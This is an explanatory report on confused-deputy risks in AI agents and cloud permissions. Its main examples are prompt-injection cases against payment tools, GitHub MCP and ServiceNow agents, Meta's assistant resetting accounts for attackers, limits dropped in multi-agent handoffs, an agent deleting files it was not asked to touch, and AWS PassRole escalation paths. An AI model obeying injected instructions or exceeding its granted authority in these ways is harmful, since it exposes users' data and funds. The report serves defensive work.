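To demonstrate the gap in LangChain, Mellafe Zuvic built tools for an imaginary merchant and gave the framework a fixed call that replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. The framework ran the call, which changed the mock account. He got the same result in LlamaIndex. Because he wrote the call himself, the demonstrations show how the frameworks handle a bad call but not how often a model would make one.

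A framework could refuse to run a payment tool until someone supplies a policy, but none of these frameworks does. The firm would still have to write the policy, because LangChain's developers cannot know which suppliers it pays, so one could argue that the check is not the frameworks' job. Mellafe Zuvic largely accepts this argument. He presents the gaps as documented design choices that leave the check to the developer, not as software vulnerabilities. He calls the frameworks confused deputies by default only where a developer adds tools with real effects and relies on the standard behavior.

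The audit does not show how many deployed agents lack the check, because some firms will have added their own. It also did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, whose code is not public.

### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

A missing check matters only if models make calls that the check would have stopped. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often each one attempted an unauthorized call after reading an injected instruction. The test software blocked the calls, so the scores are rates of attempted, not successful, theft.

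The 12 cheaper models, the kind suited to high-volume agent work, had a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The threefold difference is only a rough estimate, because both groups included models with high rates and the comparison has no confidence interval.

Among the newer models in the sweep, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.000 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.087, or roughly one attempt per eleven or twelve attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same generation as Pro, scored 0.980, almost as bad as the older GPT-4o mini's 1.000. Newer models therefore do not necessarily resist injection. A firm that used a flagship model as its orchestrator and cheaper models to read incoming mail would get little benefit from the flagship's better score. The sweep does not cover models released after June 2026.

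The wording of the attack also makes a large difference. In another set of tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injections with ones that requested the same action but presented it as necessary for the user's task:

| Model | Crude injection | Injection presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
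| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

Gemma would have appeared immune if he had tried only the crude attacks. A model that scores zero on the harder version could also appear immune without being so, since somebody may find a more effective wording. Latam-GPT's results are harder to interpret. The increase in English could be chance, and the drop in Spanish may be due to his use of a compressed version of the model, or to the model's difficulty producing correctly formatted tool calls.

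All of these paired tests used one author's attacks, delivered in one way and in a single exchange. They are good evidence that some models are easy to mislead, but weaker evidence of how often any particular model would fail when used at a firm.

### How ScopeGate checks a call

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy that the firm's staff write outside the conversation, and no model takes part in the decision. The check has five stages:

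1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool. This also stops calls to misspelled tool names or to tools that the model discovered by itself.
2. **Authorization:** each restricted argument must have a value from its list of permitted values. This is the check that the three frameworks lack.
3. **Money ceiling:** for payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
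4. **Idempotency:** some tools require an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key must come from trusted software and not from the model.
5. **Default deny:** the call runs only if it passes every stage, and any error during the check counts as a refusal.

Suppose the firm's policy lists one tool, `pay`, with three suppliers as permitted payees and a ceiling of $5,000 per payment. ScopeGate would treat the following calls differently:

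| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Delete the supplier ledger | Deny at scope |
| Pay a stranger $1,200 | Deny at authorization |
| Pay a listed supplier $9,000 | Deny at money ceiling |
| Pay a listed supplier $1,200, with no key | Deny at idempotency |
| Pay a listed supplier $1,200, with a key | Allow |

The exact form of a check matters in the money stage. An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that accepted NaN, a value computers use for an undefined number. Testing whether NaN is greater than $5,000 always returns false, so a rule that refuses only amounts above $5,000 lets it through. The corrected rule accepts an amount only if it is within the range.

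The policy must not depend on any model's output, even indirectly, or a stranger could add himself to the list of payees by sending an invoice. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to policies that a model drafts in advance and requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. A firm that has its assistant compile the list of approved suppliers from old emails would therefore undermine the check before it ran.

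### ScopeGate's results and limits

In the first test, Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around ScopeGate, including invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and missing keys. None worked. In the second, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless ones, and ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

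He then tested a mock WhatsApp payment agent with an injection disguised as a routine update to the company's finances. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air each attempted the unauthorized payout in 10 of 10 trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt.

A deterministic comparison with a list of approved accounts ought to refuse every other account, so the zeros mainly show that odd spellings and malformed values do not get past the code. One person designed the audit, the tests and the defence, and all the payments were mock ones. He lists timing attacks, longer attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents as future work. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary business.

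ScopeGate's main drawback is likely to be that it blocks legitimate actions, because the policy has to list permitted values in advance. If a new supplier sends a genuine invoice, ScopeGate will block the payment until someone adds the supplier. That may be reasonable for payees, since the list of them changes slowly. It works less well for email recipients or web searches, where useful values are hard to predict.

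The gate also does not stop an attacker who wants something the policy permits. An email could persuade the assistant to pay a listed supplier for goods that never arrived. It could also lead to five payments of $4,900, each below the ceiling and with its own key. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems in this area.

### The takeovers through Meta's support assistant

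In 2026, attackers used an AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts without prompt injection. Meta (2026) had announced in March that its new assistant could reset passwords and change profile settings for Facebook users, and would later do the same on Instagram. Meta also began offering the assistant to some people who could not log in to either service. To help them, the recovery system had to be able to send a password-reset link for an account to someone who had not logged in to it.

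404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which an attacker gives Meta's AI assistant the target's username and his own email address, with the request "Just link my new email address." According to Krebs on Security (2026), the video also shows the attacker using a connection that appears to come from near the target's hometown. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker used it to reset the password.

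Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system did not properly verify that the email address the requester gave was the one on file for the account, so it sent the reset link to an address it should have rejected. Meta attributes this to a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the support tool worked as intended. That may be true of the code, but the tool could reset passwords safely only if the check worked, so the tool and the check should count as one deputy.

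An attacker who reset a password could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and could then reach the owner's private messages, contact details, date of birth and linked accounts. The Obama White House account was among those taken over, and it briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach began on April 17, that Meta discovered it on May 31, and that it affected 20,225 people. Some of these people may have reset their own passwords, so Meta's letter describes its Nebraska count as an upper bound.

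Willison (2026) rightly comments that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection. The attacker was the assistant's own user, who openly asked for something he had no right to rather than hiding an instruction in a document. Even a perfect method for separating instructions from data would not have helped, because his request arrived as an instruction. It is still a clear case of a confused deputy, since the attacker named the account and the system used its own authority to open it.

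Attackers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts, threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security. *Stack Overflow's AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* is therefore too optimistic about people when it argues that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong and refused.

The Stack Overflow article proposes that the software confirm, from the logged-in session, that the requester owns the account. This rule would work well for most account changes but not for account recovery, which people use because they cannot log in. Meta's planned fix suits recovery better. Before it relaunches the tool, the company intends to add a check that compares the requested address with the account's existing information. If the link goes only to an address on file, the system does not need to identify the requester, because only someone with access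 to that mailbox can use the link. People who have lost access to their mailbox will need another way to prove who they are.

The policy would need a rule that checks whether the username and the email address belong together. A list of permitted values, as in ScopeGate's published procedure, would not be enough here, because each argument could be valid on its own.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again.

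### Private data exposed through connectors

A connector can also expose private data without an injection or even an agent. In March 2026, the security company UpGuard found an MCP server on the public internet that belonged to a private equity firm. Pollock (2026) reports in *Shared Context* that the server gave unrestricted read access to 8,385 tables in the firm's Snowflake database. The firm had apparently set it up so that employees' AI tools could look up company information. The server didn't require authentication, so it answered anyone who connected.

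The tables held payroll records, details of deals, the contents of employees' emails, and administrator keys for services such as Amazon's cloud. The server had permission only to read a database, but an intruder could have used those keys to control other systems. UpGuard notified the firm on Friday, March 20, and the data became inaccessible the following Monday.

Authentication would not have prevented the leak in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub stores developers' code in repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server works with the user's own account, so an agent that uses it may be able to reach both kinds. Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on the real server, using repositories its researchers had set up for the purpose.

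The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue, which is a public comment or bug report, on the user's public repository. It contained instructions for the agent.
2. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and followed it, collecting information from the user's private repositories.
4. The agent put that information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

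The published information included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and the names of private projects. By default, the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many people choose to allow every call and stop watching.

Each of these calls was permissible by itself. The user had the right to read the private repositories and to propose changes to the public one, so a check that examined one call at a time would have allowed both. No rule covered the combination. Invariant Labs proposes letting an agent use only one repository per session and blocking any call that names a different repository from an earlier call. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix between two projects. A less restrictive rule would track where data came from and block only the publication of data from private repositories.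 Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in the conclusion that GitHub cannot fix the problem alone.

GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. This closes off one damaging kind of leak, but it would not catch other private information, such as a salary or a travel plan.

A similar attack appeared in July 2026 against GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, which the company Noma Security named GitLost. The vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue, could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and posted its reply as a public comment.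 An outsider only had to open an issue and wait for it to be assigned. GitHub had safeguards against such leaks, but Noma got past them by starting the malicious request with the word "Additionally".

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, described the agent as a "credentialed actor" with access that the attacker lacked. Limiting the agent's permissions in advance would have been enough to stop it from leaking the file, whatever instructions the issue contained. A workflow that answers questions about a public repository usually doesn't need to read private ones.

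## Requests from one agent to another

An agent that lacks a permission can often ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent is then a deputy, as a tool would be, but it has to judge what it may do from a request written in ordinary text. The common protocols leave this judgment to the agent. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence, notes that MCP and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardize how messages travel but not how the receiver should decide whether to believe them. A request to pay a supplier may therefore reach the firm's bookkeeping subagent without showing who wanted the payment or whether the employee has since cancelled the task.

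### How a ticket-reading agent recruited a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage help-desk tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share work even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how an outsider to a task could exploit this:

1. He gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.
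2. As a user who could not read other people's tickets, he created a ticket. Its description contained an instruction to copy the text of someone else's ticket into this one, and to find another agent if the reader could not do so itself.
3. When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the text.
4. The low-privileged user opened his own ticket and read the confidential text.

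ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the copying. The access rules did not stop it either, because both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the system.

The attack relied on default settings. Agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, publishing an agent made it discoverable, and the available language models supported discovery. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behavior was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported that November. Administrators can change the settings, but AppOmni found that they often do not realize their agents share a team, so ServiceNow's reply is a weak defence of the defaults.

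AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of a privileged tool, and that companies put agents with different duties in separate teams. Separate teams reduce the ticket-reading agent's transitive reach, whatever a ticket contains. The findings come from a demonstration, not a known intrusion. AppOmni (2025) launched a product against such attacks that month, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing them.

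### Limits that weaken in a handoff

In the first invoice example, the assistant did not tell its subagent that the job was only to read. Such limits can get lost in handoffs even when there is no attacker.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asked for preparation and reserved certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to validate pending payments and draft a batch, but not issue it. The tools for the reserved actions were available all the same. These are the averages for five models:

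| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

With the third level, completion rose by half a point and unauthorized actions rose by eight points. Deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. The number of workers alone does not explain the increase, because networks of eight peers had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy and their rate of unauthorized actions stayed below 1%.

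The lead agent dropped more than 70% of the lost limits at the first handoff, when it restated the task. Whether a lost limit led to unauthorized actions depended on the workers. Hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the limit but took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for Nano alone. A firm that pairs a strong lead with cheap workers therefore cannot infer the team's safety from tests of the lead.

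A handoff can also repeat a limit but make it sound less binding. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

The researchers replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged in this way, through two setups for the receiving agent. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. That rate was high partly because its instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. When the researchers restored four facts (that work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do meanwhile), the rate fell to zero. Omitting only the stop status raised it to 7.0%, but omitting any other single fact did not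 raise it. A handoff should therefore state explicitly which actions are blocked, so that the next agent does not have to infer this from a summary.

A July 2026 case shows how hard it can be to identify the cause outside a laboratory. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish describes an agent that finished his task and then started a cleanup he had not requested. He said a subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), attributed such deletions mainly to a mistake with the setting that stores the home directory's location, when the agent had full access and no sandbox. If that explanation is right, a wrong instruction and excessive access together caused the harm, and a perfect record of the user's limits might not have prevented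 it.

### Delegates with wider access than their parents

A worker may be able to start its own delegate and give it tools the worker lacks. This is dangerous even before the delegate acts, because it creates authority that the user never granted.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, did not limit a new subagent's resources to those its role required. Subagents could also inherit malicious instructions from their parent's memory. The researchers propose this rule:

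resources a subagent can use ⊆ resources its role permits

The rule would stop a formatting agent from using a payment tool. But it does not compare a subagent's access with its parent's, so a formatting agent that may create subagents could create one with a payment role. A framework also has to restrict which roles each agent can create, or prevent subagents from having any access their parents lack.

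### Work that continues after a cancellation

If the employee cancels a payment after the assistant has delegated it, the subagent may still hold a valid token, because revoking the assistant's token doesn't necessarily invalidate tokens derived from it. The subagent may also keep running unsupervised after the assistant stops.

Ordinary stop commands offer limited help. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A lets an operator cancel one task at a time but does not guarantee that the cancellation will work. Microsoft's AutoGen framework cancels some tool calls and lets others finish. CrewAI, another framework, has time and iteration limits but no stop command. Work already under way usually stops only if the software doing it acts on the request. Cai and colleagues found the opposite problem in OpenClaw, where one subagent could terminate another that it had no authority over.

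Even a successful cancellation may not stop work that an agent has already handed to another service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original token and detects that the agent's process has exited. The agent had already put a message in another service's queue and made a reservation, so a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction.

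In the proposed remedy, the system first retires the original authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that could still act then installs a fence, a rule that refuses further actions under the retired authority. In a small simulated test, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and after the system retired the authority without a fence. With both measures in place, the service refused the action.

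Shutting down every subagent would be simpler, but it could interrupt other tasks that some of them are working on. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets such a subagent continue only if its work has separate, valid authority. If a service cannot confirm that it has closed every remaining path, the protocol reports the outcome as indeterminate, even after a timeout.

Stopping delegates is even harder when they belong to another organization. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that a company can control every agent in its own system but can't do so on its own in a shared one. If the company's assistant delegates work to a bank's agent, the company needs the bank's agreement to stop the work on request, and evidence that it has stopped.

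### How DelegateGuard ties a grant to a task

*DelegateGuard* addresses three of these failures: data sent to an unapproved destination, delegates with wider authority than their parents, and actions after a cancellation. A program outside the language model checks each proposed action and delegation. Every grant specifies:

- who holds it
- the purpose, such as summarizing a contract
- the kinds of data the holder may carry
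- the permitted operations
- the permitted destinations
- how many further levels of delegation it allows
- whether someone has revoked it

Suppose an orchestrator has permission to read, transform and transmit confidential contract text to produce a summary, and to delegate those permissions. It can give a formatter permission only to transform the text and send it to the user. If the contract contains an instruction to send clauses to an outside address, the permission check blocks the transmission because the formatter's grant does not include that address. The formatter also cannot add the address to a grant for another agent. Tying a grant to its holder prevents other agents from using it, and revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it.

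The researchers tested this on five workflows: email, scheduling, contracts, code review and customer records. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. Each of these attacks broke an explicit rule, so the result mainly confirms that the software enforces its rules. Further runs used scripted agents to compare DelegateGuard with other defences over complete workflows:

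| Defence | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where each kind of data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Scan of outgoing content | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list. Its remaining leaks all came from code review, where the approved destination was a public comment. DelegateGuard blocked ten other cases that the fixed list allowed. In five of them, a worker acted after a cancellation, and in the other five, a worker sent the wrong kind of data to an approved destination.

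Those results depend on correct grants and labels. When the researchers added one outside address to the initial grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The prototype also relied on workers to label the type of data they sent, so a dishonest worker could leave out the label. In a real deployment, the software that supplies the data would have to attach labels that workers cannot remove.

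DelegateGuard's perfect completion rate may also be hard to reproduce, because its initial grants came from templates for workflows with one legitimate destination each. Xu and colleagues tested a similar scheme in which delegating agents narrowed the policy at each handoff. The scheme eliminated unauthorized actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that tasks required and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 percentage points. The agents could not predict what later workers would need, so they granted too few permissions.

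Xu and colleagues got better results by comparing every call with a policy drawn from the user's original request. This reduced unauthorized actions for every model, though not to zero, and lowered overall task completion by 1.6 points. A separate model wrote the policy from only the request and the tool descriptions, so neither a stranger's email nor a careless handoff could change it. A firm can write narrow grants in advance for routine work, but for open-ended tasks it seems better to check calls against the original request than to rely on each agent to narrow the next one's authority correctly.

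### What frameworks and standards leave unmet

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything an agent's model produces. It derives eight requirements for keeping such an agent within its authority, and compares four agent systems and nine identity and authorization standards against them. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and assessed MCP from its specification.

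| Requirement | MCP | Standards, of nine, that can fully meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a person | Partly | 3 |
| Narrow authority at each handoff | No | 2 |
| Tie a credential to its holder | Partly | 3 |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | 5 |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly | 1 |
| Spread revocations promptly | Partly | 0 |
| Keep complete, tamper-evident records | No | 0 |
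| Decide outside the model | Partly | 3 |

None of the standards fully covers revocation, the requirement that matters most for orphaned delegates. The ratings are the researchers' own interpretations, and their two assessments of MCP differ on key replacement, revocation and records. According to both, MCP does not narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower token for each handoff and checks every call. In 2,000 random simulations, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it received its parent's full credential. The gap depends on the size of the simulated environment, but the number of actions possible through the broker would stay small however many tools a firm added.

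Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is too broad. Like the permission checks described earlier, the broker would still let a false invoice lead to a payment that the subagent is allowed to make. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not tested the broker with a live model.

### Whether agents can learn to question a request

An agent that asked for proof of authority would be a useful second defence. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of existing models, not from training experiments. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave four models tasks such as paying an expense claim, with an invalid proof of approval and a record, hidden from the model, showing that the claim was false. The models tried to go ahead at very different rates:

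| Model | Attempts despite an invalid approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% |

Training may account for some of this difference, but a low rate does not prove that a model can recognize genuine authority. In another experiment, which required approval from two of three approvers, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims. Information about the sender did not reliably help models distinguish true claims from false ones. When messages came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and their rates of acting on true claims rose by about as much.

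Instructions can make an agent more careful. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, prompting agents to check for authorization cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the handoffs were still damaged. However, an agent can check only what it can see. It may notice that an approval has expired, but it cannot verify a digital signature from a message that only describes it.

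Training agents to distrust every message would also go too far. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes a document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision from a permission checker that the system's designers have told the agent to obey. An agent has to refuse to follow the document but obey the checker, although both may arrive as tool output.

The service that carries out an action is better placed to verify an approval than the model requesting it. In the expense experiment, software at this step rejected every invalid proof, including those that Nemotron and Llama had accepted. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the models the correct records, and the models chose a safe next step every time. The software check cannot detect a false approval from someone entitled to give one. When Llama received false claims with enough valid signatures from compromised approvers, it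 requested the action every time, and the software allowed it.

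## Taking on and passing roles in cloud systems

Cloud providers deliberately let one identity act through another. A program running in the cloud needs access to files, databases and other services. Engineers usually give it a role, which is a cloud identity with its own permissions that people or programs can take on temporarily. This avoids storing long-lived passwords in the program. But an agent with few permissions of its own may then be able to use roles that control a firm's whole cloud account.

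### The two policies of a role

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role has two policies. The permissions policy lists what the role may do and to which resources. The trust policy lists who may take on the role, such as an employee, another role, an AWS service or another company's account.

A principal can make use of a role in two ways:

- **Role assumption:** the principal asks AWS for temporary credentials for the role. If the policies allow it, the principal can act with the role's permissions until the credentials expire. One role may be able to take on another, which creates a chain.
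- **Role passing:** the principal attaches the role to a service, for example when setting up a virtual machine. The service then takes on the role whenever it needs to. The trust policy has to name the service, but it does not have to name the principal.

Passing a role is easier to overlook than taking one on, because a principal may be able to pass a role that it can't take on itself. In an example from AWS, Alice has no permission to use Amazon's file storage, but she can pass a role that has this permission to a service, which then uses the storage on her behalf.

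Each service is therefore a potential confused deputy. A request to create a program in the cloud contains the name of a role, much as a request to Tymshare's compiler contained the name of a file. If the service checked only whether it could use the role itself, anyone who could create programs could name the most powerful role in the account. AWS prevents this with a separate permission, PassRole. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* lists three conditions for passing a role successfully:

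1. The principal has permission to pass that particular role, and no other policy forbids it.
2. The role's trust policy names the service.
3. The principal and the role belong to the same account.

PassRole is only a permission that the service checks, so AWS's activity log has no entry for it. To find out which role was passed, an investigator has to find the entry logged when someone created or changed the program.

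### A deployment agent that may pass any role

Suppose the firm has a deployment agent that publishes small programs called functions, which an AWS service runs on demand. The agent has permission to create functions, run them and pass any role. The firm's account contains four roles:

| Role | What its permissions policy allows | Who may take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read the invoice folder | Function service |
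| Payroll job | Read and change the payroll file | Function service |
| Role manager | Change the policies of any role | Function service |
| Database backup | Copy the customer database | Virtual-machine service |

None of the agent's own permissions mentions invoices, payroll or customers. Its effective authority grows as follows:

1. The agent creates a function with the invoice reader or payroll role. It wrote the function's code, so it can use either role's permissions as it likes.
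2. It creates another function with the role manager role. That function can change the policies of every role in the account.
3. It has the function add the function service to the database backup role's trust policy. The agent can then pass that role too.

The third step would work even if the firm had reserved the database role for virtual machines. The agent could also use the role manager to give any role more permissions, so the agent's effective authority covers the whole account.

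advancedweb.hu's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to add the permissions of every role that an identity can pass to the identity's own. This is a useful upper bound, but it can overstate what a principal can do. Some services perform only a fixed operation with a role, such as sending a database's performance figures to a log, and give the principal no chance to run code of its own.

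### Closing the path

The firm could let the agent pass only the invoice reader role, and only to the function service. The agent could still publish functions that read invoices, but it could no longer reach the payroll file, the role policies or the customer database by passing a role.

In this example, the limit on roles provides nearly all the protection. If the firm let the agent pass any role but only to the function service, all three steps would still succeed. The limit on services matters when a role trusts several of them. AWS recommends naming only one service in each trust policy, a practice that makes the limit on services largely unnecessary.

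Firms with many roles often use a naming pattern to specify which ones an agent can pass. An agent might be allowed to pass every role whose name begins with `invoice-`, including roles created later. A new role called `invoice-payments` would then extend the agent's authority without any change to the agent's policy. AWS warns against using tags on roles to control who can pass them, because the results are unreliable.

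The agent can still gain the use of a role if it can change existing functions. The firm's monthly payroll function already has the payroll role, so an agent that replaces its code can use that role without passing a role itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) treats this as a separate kind of escalation because it depends on what already exists in the account. The agent needs a function that has a useful role and will run after the change, and the monthly payroll function meets both conditions. The firm should therefore also limit which functions the agent may change.

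### When a vendor serves several customers

A company can also let another company's account take on one of its roles. Suppose the firm hires a vendor to monitor its cloud spending and creates a role for the vendor to take on. The vendor takes on similar roles for its many other customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how one of them could exploit this. He gives the vendor the identifier of the firm's role, which isn't secret, and says the role is his own. The vendor then takes on the role and shows him the firm's data. AWS allows this because the firm authorized the vendor.

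The external ID prevents this:

1. The vendor generates a different ID for each customer, such as 12345 for the firm and 67890 for the other customer.
2. The firm adds a condition to its role's trust policy that requires the ID 12345.
3. When the vendor works for the other customer, it sends 67890 with its request, and AWS refuses access to the firm's role.

The vendor has to choose the IDs, because otherwise the other customer could pick the firm's ID, 12345, for himself. Merely learning the firm's ID would not help him, because he cannot change the ID the vendor sends. In a blog post, AWS explains that the ID lets the party taking on a role "assert the circumstances" in which it is operating. Tymshare's "switch hats" call had the same purpose, but external IDs let the vendor act in a separate capacity for each customer.

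The protection depends on the vendor's software sending the right ID. If the vendor lets an AI agent choose the ID, a prompt injection might lead the agent to choose the wrong one. It is safer for ordinary software to take the ID from the customer's login session.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 2% of the roles its customers had created for outside vendors did not require an external ID. Organizations had an average of 10.2 vendor roles, so about one role was unprotected for every five organizations. Another 10% of the integrations were dangerously overprivileged, meaning the vendor could read all the data in the account or take it over, so excessive permissions appear to be the more common problem. An external ID doesn't limit those permissions, because it controls which customer the vendor is working for, not what the role permits. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity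 Trap* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations had external accounts that could take on roles with highly risky permissions.

### When one cloud service calls another

The same confusion can arise between two services of one provider. Suppose the firm wants AWS's logging service to write its records to a storage bucket (a container for files), so it adds the service to the bucket's policy. The policy now lets the service write to the bucket no matter who configured it. An outsider who learns the bucket's name could set up logging in their own AWS account and send the records to the firm's bucket, where they would mix with the firm's own logs.

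To prevent this, AWS services include information about whom they are working for in their requests. The firm can add a condition that compares this information with an expected value:

| Condition | What the service must be working for |
|---|---|
| Source account | A particular AWS account |
| Source resource | A particular resource, such as one logging configuration |
| Source organization | Any account in a particular organization |
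| Source organization path | Any account in a particular part of an organization |

A source-account condition is enough to stop logging configurations in other accounts from writing to the firm's bucket. A source-resource condition would also stop other logging configurations in the firm's own account from doing so.

The conditions can also go in a role's trust policy, as AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* shows for a service that deploys cloud resources. Trend Micro recommends them for the roles that agents use in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents. Without them, an attacker might be able to take on a firm's role through AgentCore.

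An administrator can set one resource control policy for a whole organization instead of editing every bucket's policy. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 47% of organizations used bucket policies to restrict access by account, organization or network, while only 0.4% used resource control policies. Datadog counted a broad set of conditions, so the share using source conditions in particular may be lower.

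External IDs and source conditions both show whom the deputy is serving, which is information the Tymshare system lacked. But they identify only a customer, an account or a resource, which is too coarse to catch a prompt injection. If a stranger's email leads the firm's own deployment agent to misconfigure a service, the request still comes from the expected account and passes the check.

### Equivalents in Google Cloud and Azure

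Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure use the word "role" for a set of permissions, and have other names for the identities that programs take on.

In Google Cloud, this identity is a service account. A principal with the right permission can obtain a short-lived token for a service account. Google calls this impersonation, and it corresponds to role assumption. Attaching a service account to a virtual machine corresponds to role passing and requires a separate permission to act as that account.

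In Azure, an engineer can attach a managed identity to a resource such as a virtual machine. Programs on the machine can then get tokens for that identity without storing a password. An agent that can attach identities to machines, or change the programs on a machine that already has one, presents the same problem as the deployment agent.

Default identities can have broad permissions. Datadog found in its 2024 data that 13% of Google Cloud virtual machines could edit most of their project because they used the default service account with unrestricted scope. Another 20% could read all the project's stored files for the same reason. In AWS, fewer than 1% of virtual machines had administrator permissions, but over 18% had more permissions than they should.

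### Tools that search for escalation paths

A person can trace the deployment agent's path through four roles by hand, but real accounts are much larger. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, studied two real configurations, obtained from a cloud security startup, that averaged 204 users, roles and other entities and 1,854 permissions. Security teams therefore use software that reads an account's policies and searches for privilege escalation, any way for a principal to gain permissions that nobody meant it to have.

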